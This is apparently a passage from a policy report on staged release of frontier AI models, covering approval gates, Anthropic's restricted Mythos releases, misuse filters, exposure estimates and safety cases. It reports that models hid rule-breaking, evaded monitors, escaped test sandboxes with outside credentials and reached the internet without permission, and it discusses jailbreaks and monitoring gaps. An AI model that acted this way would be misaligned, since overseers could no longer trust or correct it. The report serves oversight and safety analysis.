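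The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview replaced Anthropic's practice of allowing internal use as soon as tests during training suggested that a version was ready. After the incidents with early versions, Anthropic changed the model's training and added tests for reckless behaviour. It plans to repeat the review for future models, rehearse it on earlier versions and run more of the tests inside the tools its staff use.

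### Four gates

These experiences suggest a sequence of four gates. At each gate, work stops until a named person approves the next step. The evidence improves from one gate to the next, so the company should allow less at the early ones.

| Before | Evidence the company can have | Reasons to wait |
|---|---|---|
| A large training run | Behaviour of earlier models and smaller runs; attempts by testers to break the containment | Untested containment or monitoring; nobody on duty who can stop the run |
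| Wide internal use | Tests of a nearly finished version; its answers to past staff requests; use by a small group | Attempts to evade monitoring or exceed permissions |
| Partner access | Records of monitored internal use; tests with and without safeguards; checks on the partner's security | A serious incident without a tested remedy |
| General availability | Partners' experience; attacks on the filters by outside testers; outside review | Residual risk above the company's stated limit |

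Before a large training run, the company has no model to test, but it can test the conditions of the run. In August OpenAI held back its largest planned run while it used smaller ones to study model behaviour and check its safeguards. It has also proposed safety cases for training. Anthropic screens its training tasks beforehand for any that would reward cheating. It fixed many but acknowledges that it missed others. A larger model may also behave differently from a smaller one, so approval should specify conditions for stopping the run. If unauthorised internet access had been one of them, OpenAI would have had to pause in late May, when its team noticed the problem.

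Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview is the best-documented example of a check before wide internal use. During the review, the company kept the model out of tools that would let it act on its own, limited access to a small group and ran about a dozen sets of tests at once. Testers replayed a week of real staff requests and tried to get the model to steal its own weights, but it refused. They also found that it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden tasks without alerting a monitor. Research leaders reviewed the findings and approved wider use.

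The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only in later monitored use. Anthropic blames the review's short duration, the small group and the difficulty of simulating very long tasks. Some of the behaviour was also rare. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it. At a rate of one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 interactions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Tests designed to provoke the behaviour could find it sooner, but only if the testers had thought of it. A company should therefore widen internal access in steps and grant the most powerful permissions last.

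Monitored internal use gave Anthropic much better evidence for the next gate, partner access. But Anthropic had also shared some early versions with outside pilot users, exposing them to the model before it had been fully corrected. When Anthropic announced the limited release, it urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse harm. By general availability, the company can also draw on what partners have found, but many more people will try to get around the safeguards.

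Each approval should cover a specific version of the model with specific permissions. If the company trains the model much further or connects it to more sensitive systems, it should repeat the relevant tests. For a model that will never reach partners or customers, like the one behind most of the July attack, the company has to repeat them at the first two gates, because no later review will catch problems missed there.

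## What does a restricted release achieve?

After approving a model for partners, a company can restrict access to them for months, so that they benefit from the model while most attackers can't use it. How well this works depends on the controls on those partners and on how soon someone else releases a similar model to the public.

### How the restrictions work

The most detailed public example is Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Security professionals can apply to it for access to the company's Claude Mythos models and to have fewer requests blocked on its other recent models. The program has had three tiers since October 2026.

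| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences; writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids; research on the most severe techniques | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

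Vetting makes it less likely that the company gives the model to a criminal. An individual applicant must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration number, and a firm that tests other companies' defences must also show evidence of its competence, such as a recognised accreditation. These checks should stop most amateurs, but they are weaker against a government or a rich gang, which can set up a real company with real employees. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which leaves little time to find out whether a plausible company is a front.

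Contractual limits work on users who have something to lose. At every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, election interference, the mass destruction of data and attacks that flood a system until it stops working. Approved organisations may normally use the models only for their own security work, and need separate approval for each service they offer to customers. A bank will probably obey such terms, but a criminal who has got through the vetting won't, so the company also needs a way to detect misuse.

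Anthropic normally retains data from everyone in the programme to monitor for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw a user's access if it finds any. The retained data help most in detecting attacks spread over many requests that each look harmless alone. However, monitoring often detects misuse only after it has happened, and organisations exempt from data retention can use the programme for internal work without monitoring.

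An attacker can also steal an approved account, so applicants must attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. The two higher tiers add background checks and company-controlled devices, and their caps on users leave fewer accounts to steal. But applicants themselves declare that they meet these requirements, so the value of the declarations depends on whether anyone checks them.

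Misuse filters act on individual requests. They reduce the risk from users the company hasn't vetted and from vetted users who ask for more than their tier allows. If the filters block a whole field, the company is withholding the model's capability in that field from most users. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models block most cyber work.

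If a company widens access in stages, and waits for evidence from one stage before it starts the next, a fault in the model or its filters can show up while few people can exploit it.

Most of these controls target people, so they do little about a model that takes harmful actions nobody asked for. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), most of which the models could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5, which partners received in June, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was in a test, so some of the improvement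 may not carry over to real use.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first made a restricted release of this kind with Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, names eleven outside launch partners. Seven make widely used technology (Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco), two sell security products (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), and the other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

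Partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws the project had fixed.

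Anthropic published three early discoveries after the software's maintainers had fixed the flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. For the third, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to give an ordinary account complete control of the machine.

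By 22 May, Anthropic had reported more than 10,000 flaws, all of which it rates as high or critical in severity, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) gives a later figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Some participants reported this number themselves, and Anthropic has not published how severe the flaws were or how many have been fixed. The consultancy Booz Allen said that one analyst had used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months.

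On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, for a total of about 200. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it had chosen organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners included power, water and healthcare organisations, and each had to meet security requirements first. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

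In October Anthropic announced that existing Glasswing members would move into Specialized Access, its most permissive tier. But the company says most organisations defending critical infrastructure don't need this tier. A company that widens access in stages should also be willing to reduce it for early users who turn out to need less.

### The break-in through a supplier

Outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web relays a Bloomberg report of 21 April that they were a small group who met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to gather information about unreleased models. They apparently guessed the model's web address from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models.

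According to Fortune (2026), one member of the group worked as a third-party contractor for Anthropic, and the group also used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that helps companies train AI. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but it had used the model continuously and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence of any impact so far.

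If Bloomberg's account is right, Anthropic's vetting of its partners did not keep the group out, because the group came in through a supplier. The group then kept its access for two weeks despite Anthropic's monitoring. The intruders seem to have been more curious than malicious, and they demonstrated their access to a journalist. A criminal group would have kept quiet, so a second intrusion could have gone unreported.

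### One model, two releases

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with filters and released Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners with the cyber filters lifted.

When one of Fable 5's classifiers flags a request as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also planned a version for selected biology researchers without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cyber filters. Each vetted group would then receive only the capability it needs, which is an advantage over a single restricted model.

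The split changed which control mattered most for the general public. Ordinary customers couldn't use the model at all in April, but from June anyone could, and keeping its hacking ability from criminals depended almost entirely on the filters.

Anthropic's evidence for the filters is fairly strong but incomplete:

- With the filters blocking requests, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tests. Nobody tried to get around the filters in those tests.
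- One outside tester sent harmful cyber requests, some of them disguised with any of 30 publicly known techniques. Fable 5 complied with none, but each attempt consisted of a single request.
- Outsiders hunting for a reward spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the filters across many kinds of request. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

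Anthropic accepts that it probably can't rule out universal jailbreaks. It aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can detect them before anybody uses them at scale. It therefore began to require 30-day retention of business customers' data on models at this level. The case for the filters rests partly on this monitoring, because a filter that occasionally fails is much safer if somebody notices the attempts to get past it.

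Broad filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic initially sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, acknowledged in Fortune (2026) that the filters might initially stop some harmless requests. Developers complained. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that with Fable 5.1, in September, some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions. Fable 5.2 cut cyber blocks by about another 60% in early tests. A user who got both reductions would see about 16% as many cyber blocks as in June.

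Anthropic says that the filters in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1. This is plausible, because a more precise filter can block fewer harmless requests and still catch the dangerous ones. But a looser filter would also block fewer requests. To tell whether the 5.2 filters are more precise or just looser, outsiders would need to know what share of dangerous requests each version catches when tested on the same attacks.

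Filters have also become more important because the restricted and generally available models now have similar abilities. Anthropic asked its models to rediscover 1,829 published flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5, a generally available model, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. Mythos may have a larger lead on harder problems. A security firm reported that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. Still, anyone who can defeat the filters on Opus 5.5 gets most of the ability that Anthropic reserves for vetted users, at least as measured by Anthropic's test.

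OpenAI uses a similar arrangement with fewer published levels. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how OpenAI vetted security researchers and organisations and gave them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. In September it released GPT-6 Astra but limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to selected users. Both companies therefore sell one version to the public and give only vetted users access to the dangerous abilities.

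Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% shows why neither company can rely on filters alone. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would get at least one answer 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and one answer is rarely enough for an attack. A company that notices the first few failed attempts can close the account before the later ones.

### How much exposure remains

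Anterola and colleagues put numbers on these choices with an exposure multiplier, which scales the expected harm from a model according to who can use it. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1. They break the multiplier for each kind of attacker into five parts:

*multiplier = (access × capability × use × missed detection) + leakage*

Access is the share of attackers who get in, and capability is how much of the model's ability is available to them. Use is how heavily they can run the model, and missed detection is the share of them that monitoring misses. Leakage covers routes that avoid these controls. As an invented example, suppose 5% of attackers get in, the model has its full ability, usage limits halve how heavily they can run it, and monitoring misses 20% of them. The first four parts multiply to 0.5%. If leakage adds 0.3%, the multiplier is 0.8% relative to public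 access.

Because leakage is added at the end, a company can't reduce it by improving its vetting or filters. If leakage in this example rose to 1.3%, the total would be at least 1.3% even if the company's vetting rejected every attacker. The Discord group's access to Mythos Preview is a case of leakage.

The table shows their multipliers for three kinds of attacker and the total harm that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add each year across all kinds of attacker.

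| Release condition | Low-skilled criminals | Gangs attacking large companies | State-level attackers | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | $136 billion |
| Public access | 1 | 1 | 1 | $68 billion |
| Public access with filters | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | $39 billion |
| Vetted users | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.09 | $0.3 billion |
| Company staff | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

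To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level ($1 billion out of $68 billion). On these figures, vetted access stays within that limit, while filtered public access far exceeds it.

Like most inputs to the harm figures, the multipliers are the researchers' own estimates, which they call "uncited author priors". The researchers describe them as targets for an audit, not measurements of any existing safeguard. The total is sensitive to these estimates. If vetted access left gangs that attack large companies with 4.7% of their exposure under public release, instead of 0.9%, that change alone would bring the total to $1 billion.

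The figure for filtered access is equally uncertain. Filters would have to prevent about 98.5% of the harm to meet the limit, and Anterola and colleagues assume that they prevent about 42%. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 suggest much better filters than that, but they can't show how often determined criminals would get through over months of trying. An auditor who wanted to replace these guesses would have to measure:

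- how often identity checks accept a false or stolen identity, including a faked selfie;
- how often attackers defeat the filters;
- how much misuse gets past the monitoring;
- how often outsiders take over approved accounts, or insiders misuse them;
- how often attackers get access indirectly, for example through front companies;
- how well the company protects the model's weights from theft.

Some of these numbers may not be public. A company could supply several from its own records or by hiring testers to attack its vetting. The auditor would also need separate results for different kinds of attackers, since an identity check that stops nearly every petty fraudster may stop very few intelligence agencies. Gangs that attack large companies account for about a quarter of the estimated harm under public access and about half under vetted access, because vetting excludes less capable criminals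 more effectively.

Like the harm figures, the multiplier leaves out defenders, so it doesn't include the flaws they would have fixed if a restriction hadn't denied them access to the model.

### How long the head start lasts

The strongest argument for restricting a model like Mythos Preview is that defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. That would give defenders roughly eight to 14 months from the launch of Glasswing.

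Rivals began catching up sooner. GPT-5.5, released 16 days after Mythos Preview, also completed the simulated network attack, though less often. OpenAI announced that Astra had met its Critical threshold on 1 September, less than five months after Glasswing began. Anterola and colleagues cite an Epoch AI analysis in which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, but its advantage in discovering flaws was less clear. They also mention TitanCA, a system of coordinated AI agents that has found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

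OpenAI put its own safeguards on GPT-5.5 and Astra, so their release did not end the head start. The head start ends when attackers can use a comparable model without effective safeguards, most obviously an open-weight one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models with less than $200 of computing power.

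How much defenders gain also depends on how fast they can fix the flaws they find. Anthropic says that the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. Three security organisations concluded in a joint report, quoted by CyberScoop, that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than others can patch them. CyberScoop also reports that Claude Security, a product then based on the publicly available Opus 4.8, had helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is useful, but partners were finding far more flaws than that.

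Anthropic has moved some of its support from finding flaws to fixing them. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund of usage credits, announced in August, for open-source developers who repair flaws. Credits pay for the model's work, but a person who knows the software still has to decide which repairs are safe, and users then have to install them. The best measure of the head start would therefore be the number of serious flaws defenders have removed from systems in use, which Anthropic's published totals don't include.

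Even a few months can be useful for widely shared software. When Linux's maintainers fix the kernel, every organisation that installs the update benefits, whether or not it has access to Mythos. A company that runs old, custom-built software gets no such benefit unless it can use a comparable model itself.

### Who gets access

Restriction gives the developer power over other companies' security. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and called Anthropic and OpenAI the industry's "kingmakers". Several Glasswing partners sell security products, so early access could also help them compete with firms that lack it. Anthropic reasonably chose organisations whose failure would affect the most people, but this favours large firms, many of which already have good security teams.

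Access also differed between countries. According to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 cybersecurity* (2026), Glasswing had no Indian members at first. Indian software meanwhile faced the same attackers as software elsewhere. Nasscom, India's technology trade body, reportedly wrote to Anthropic to argue that Indian companies should be included because they maintain code used worldwide. The June expansion included India, though Anthropic didn't name the recipients there.

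Anthropic has since widened access considerably. Individual researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access, and enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the verification programme. Claude Security scans code and tracks repairs, so it gives defenders some of the model's ability with less freedom to misuse it. But the US government helps review applications for the top tier, which may put foreign operators of power grids or banking systems at a disadvantage.

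Anthropic also decides who qualifies and may withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Toh and Jain argue that an independent body should define the tiers and oversee access to them. This would reduce the developer's power to favour its customers, but the body would need staff who could judge security work as quickly as Anthropic now does.

### Is it marketing?

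Some critics think calling a model too dangerous to release is a way to sell it, a charge OpenAI also faced over GPT-2. Tech Brew observed that Anthropic had spent two months describing Mythos as too dangerous to ship before selling a version with guardrails. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) puts the gap at less than three months. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were considering stock market listings at the time.

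The critics' best evidence is the timing of Anthropic's own announcements. On 2 June the company wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and said its safeguards were now robust enough. Anthropic didn't explain the change. It may have finished the decisive tests that week, or been too cautious in the earlier statement.

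The danger was real, not invented for marketing. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview independently, and software maintainers fixed real flaws that the model had found. Anthropic also gave up the revenue that a general release in April would have brought in. A restriction can be justified on safety grounds and also be good publicity, and a company has little reason to separate the two.

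Outsiders could judge the motive better if the company said in advance what would end the restriction. In April Anthropic said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, but it did not say how many of those outputs the safeguards would have to block or who would check.

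## What is a safety case, and how does it differ from a restricted release?

In April 2026 Anthropic left open how good its safeguards would have to be before everyone could use a model like Claude Mythos Preview. To settle this, a company would have to explain why a particular release is safe enough, in enough detail for others to look for mistakes. Engineers in other industries call such an explanation a safety case.

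### The parts of a safety case

In 2024 Anthropic adopted a definition of a safety case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for one application in one environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise ties a safety case to deploying a system "in a given way", and treats publishing a model's weights and offering access over the internet as different ways.

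A safety case starts with a top claim that the risk from a particular model, in a particular use and setting, is below a stated limit. The company breaks this claim into sub-claims that together imply it, and supports each one with evidence, such as test results or security records. It also lists the doubts that remain and the assumptions it relies on but hasn't shown to be true. Finally, someone with the power to reject the case reviews it, because otherwise it would only be the company's argument in its own favour.

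A safety case has to explain why its evidence supports its claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises one AI framework for putting evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the two. Suppose a model fails 50 hacking puzzles. To conclude that it poses no such risk, the company must also argue that a model capable of a novel attack would have solved some of the puzzles, and that the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed. Critics can then challenge either step. According to ARI, making developers state their assumptions and uncertainties imposes a discipline that system cards and safety frameworks can't provide alone.

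"Safe" here means that the residual risk is acceptable, so somebody has to decide how much risk to accept. British safety regulation generally asks companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until going further would cost grossly more than it was worth. A named risk owner then accepts the remaining risk or pays to reduce it further. This approach is harder to apply to a possible catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues point out that a conventional risk assessment multiplies probability by severity, so even a negligible chance of human extinction would seem to count as an infinite risk. They think the "reasonably practicable" test eases this problem. The test gives a company a way to proceed, but it doesn't establish that the company is the right body to accept such a risk for everyone else.

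### From nuclear plants to frontier models

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and regulations from 1992 require them for offshore installations. The method later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that runs from the top claim down to the evidence.

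In these industries, engineers begin the safety case while designing the system and keep it up to date until they retire the system. They consider an aircraft engine safe mainly because of their design decisions. Testing how it withstands a bird strike is one step among many.

AI researchers began working seriously on safety cases in 2024, when AISI started a research programme on them. AISI's researchers later drafted a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability, and a sketch of how to argue that a company can control a model that might work against it. Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for models more dangerous than any it had at the time, and warned that a full case would need far more detail and could easily be hundreds of pages long.

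In 2025, the first International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, an international list of research priorities, drew on this work. Google DeepMind has written safety cases into its framework.

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety-critical systems at the University of York, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. They say most of the AI work concerns deployment. A developer tests a finished model and calls it safe because the tests found nothing wrong, and the argument barely covers the developer's earlier choices about training data and design. This is a fair description of much of the literature, although developers understand much less than aircraft engineers do about how their design choices affect the finished product.

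### Three kinds of argument

Most AI safety cases rely on one or more of three arguments: that the model can't do the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model can be trusted not to do it.

The simplest safety case argues that the model is unable to cause the harm. If a model can't manage even the easy stages of an attack, the company doesn't have to show that its customers are honest or that its filters work. This inability argument can support publishing the weights, provided the testers also tried to improve the model with further training. But a failed test is weaker evidence of inability than a passed test is of ability, so the company needs a wide gap between what the model can do and what the harm requires. For hacking, the most capable models no longer have that gap. Mythos Preview has taken over a simulated corporate network, and OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

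Once a model is able to help someone cause harm, the company has to argue that its safeguards will stop anyone from using it that way. The important evidence comes from attacks on the safeguards. Anthropic relied on this kind of argument when it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with filters. One new technique can get past a filter that has withstood thousands of hours of attacks, so the company also has to show that it would notice the technique in use and could respond in time.

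A trust argument is about how the model itself behaves. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, is examining one at OpenAI. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, which here means working covertly against the developer's intentions:

- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
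- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim is more important than its place in the list suggests, because if a model could hide its reasoning, clean test results and a clean record of internal use would show only that nobody had seen any subversion.

Trust is also a matter of degree. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo used a training method to cut the risk that a model would scheme, or secretly pursue its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. The company would still have to accept the remaining risk or address it with safeguards.

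A company can also argue that a model is contained, so that it has no way to reach anything it could damage.

Companies can combine these arguments and change the balance between them over time. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least certain how the model will behave. As more people get access, it relies more on the model's alignment and on controls built into the product.

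### An illustration: a hacking model for 50 organisations

The example below is invented, including its numbers. A company has a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. It wants to let 50 vetted organisations use the model for six months to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The model will stay on the company's servers.

The company's top claim is that this access has less than a 1% chance, over those six months, of leading to a cyberattack that causes more than $100 million of damage and would not otherwise have happened. The company can't argue that the model is unable to help with such an attack, so it lists the routes to one and argues that its safeguards make each route unlikely. For each route, it multiplies three estimates.

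| Route | Chance that it begins | Chance that controls don't stop it in time | Chance that it then leads to such an attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee of an approved organisation misuses the model | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0.20% |
| An outsider takes over an approved account | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0.40% |
| An outsider gets in through a supplier and avoids the monitoring | 2% | 100% | 10% | 0.20% |
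| The model attacks a system without being asked | 5% | 10% | 2% | 0.01% |
| A thief copies the weights | 0.1% | 100% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Total | | | | 0.86% |

Each row is a sub-claim, and the company offers evidence for its estimates:

- For employees and stolen accounts, it uses records of misuse and account theft at similar organisations.
- For the monitoring, testers posed as approved users and tried 200 times to prepare an attack. The company failed to stop 28 of these attempts in time, or 14%. The true rate could plausibly be almost 20%, so the company uses 20%.
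- For suppliers, it audited every outside firm with access to its systems and found none that could reach the model. The 2% reflects the chance that the audit missed one.
- For unrequested attacks, it has two months of monitored internal use and a set of tests designed to tempt the model into breaking out.
- For the weights, a hired team spent a month trying to steal them and failed.
- For the chance that undetected misuse leads to a major attack, outside experts gave estimates from 3% to 10%, and the company uses the highest.

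The weakest assumption is that real attackers are no better than the testers at avoiding the monitoring. A patient criminal could hide an attack among weeks of legitimate work, which a tester with a few days can't do. Misuse by employees and stolen accounts make up 0.60 of the 0.86 percentage points, and both estimates depend on this assumption. If the monitoring missed about 25% of attempts instead of 20%, the total would reach 1%.

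The company therefore states in advance what would defeat its case. It will hire a second team, explain how the monitoring works and give them two months to try to get past it. If more than a quarter of their attempts succeed, the company will suspend access until it has a better control.

A real incident could invalidate the case sooner. After a break-in like the one that reportedly gave outsiders access to Mythos Preview, this company could hardly defend its 2% estimate for suppliers. If the true figure were above 3.4%, the total would exceed the limit.

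The reviewer can also reject the case even though the total is below the company's 1% limit. Suppose the company could halve the number of stolen accounts by sending each user a cheap hardware key to log in with. This would cut the total to 0.66%, so under the "reasonably practicable" standard the company should do it.

A good reviewer would also look for risks missing from the company's table, such as the theft of the lists of unrepaired flaws that the 50 organisations will build up. A thief who stole one of those lists could exploit the flaws without the model.

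The 0.86% is much less certain than it looks, because it combines a few measurements with several educated guesses. But the calculation shows that the company would learn far more from a second test of its monitoring than from another month of attempts to steal the weights.

### A decision about access and an argument about safety

When a company restricts a release, it decides who may use the model. A safety case is an argument that can support or undermine that decision. The two are easy to confuse because the vetting and monitoring that a company sets as terms of access can also appear in its safety case, where it must give evidence for its claims about them.

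| | Restricted release | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Who may use the model, and on what terms? | Why is this use safe enough? |
| Evidence needed | Proof that each applicant qualifies | Tests of the model and of every safeguard in the argument |
| Who must be convinced | The managers who grant access | A reviewer with the power to reject the case |
| How it fails | Unapproved people get in, or approved users or the model do harm | A claim is false, a danger is missing or an assumption no longer holds |
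| When it expires | When the company ends it, or when attackers have a comparable model without effective safeguards | When the model, users, safeguards or threats change, or on a fixed review date |

A company can have either a safety case or a restricted release without the other. Project Glasswing was a restricted release, but Anthropic's framework didn't require a safety case for it because the framework had no cyber threshold. The company therefore didn't have to argue under the framework that the project's partners could safely have such a strong hacking tool under the project's controls.

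A company can also have a safety case without restricting the release. If it can make a convincing inability argument, which shows that a model is too weak to cause serious harm, it could justify selling the model to anyone, and perhaps publishing its weights. Restricting such a model would deprive people of a useful tool without making anyone safer.

GPT-6 Astra comes closer to having both a safety case and a restricted release, because OpenAI restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities and published much of its evidence that the safeguards were sufficient. To assess OpenAI's argument, a reader would also need to know how well each safeguard had to perform.

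Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM 2 without a required test, and they had neither a safety case nor a restricted release. Lacking both does little damage if a model is harmless, but the developer needs at least a short argument that the model is incapable of causing harm (an inability argument) to know that it is.

A restricted release needs its own safety case partly because approved users often get a more dangerous product. Glasswing partners, for example, got Mythos 5 without the cyber filters on the public version, so a safety case based on those filters would not have covered them. Some partners also run systems that many millions of people depend on, so a stolen account or a reckless action by the model could do more damage there than it could at an ordinary customer.

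A safety case for 50 organisations doesn't cover a public release either. If the company in the illustration invited 500 organisations as careful as the original 50, it should expect ten times as many misused and stolen accounts, and those two routes alone would bring the risk to about 6%. If it released the model to the public, it would also lose its vetting, and criminals could open accounts themselves. It would then need a new case based mainly on its filters, with evidence that the first case didn't contain.

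A company that wants to widen access should therefore identify and replace the claims in its safety case that depend on how many people have access now or who they are. Some of the existing evidence will still be useful. For example, six months of use by partners could show how often the model takes harmful actions on its own, but it would reveal little about how strangers would try to misuse it.

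### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI wants to apply the method before there is a finished model to release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives scores that shape its later behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

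The documentation has to cover the model's alignment, its containment and the monitoring of the run. Some safeguards address problems with the evidence itself. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends tracking how often models recognise tests and setting levels of recognition that would block further progress. It also recommends hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score its work. Otherwise the model might learn to write reasoning that earns higher scores, and monitors could no longer rely on it.

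The best part of the proposal is its procedure for challenging a case. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another staff member looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which includes a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

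This last rule might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A safety case for OpenAI's training runs in May 2026 would presumably have included a claim that agents could not reach the internet without permission. That claim would have failed when agents did so, which would have led to a pause if the team that noticed some of the activity had known that the safety case depended on the claim.

OpenAI's proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release, as The Indian Express notes, so approval of a training run would not settle whether staff or customers may use the resulting model. Feakins and colleagues have warned against separating the stages in this way, because choices made at one stage affect the risks at the next. But the proposal does address training decisions, which they found missing from most earlier AI safety cases. OpenAI could meet both concerns by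 carrying the claims and unresolved doubts from each training case into the case for internal use, and then into the case for release.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, writes that the proposal would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out, but that even then it would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. The newsletter suggests giving vetoes to the board and to technical staff as well, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. It also argues that OpenAI should count an attempt at misaligned behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. This is sensible, since a blocked attempt is evidence against any claim that the model can be trusted.

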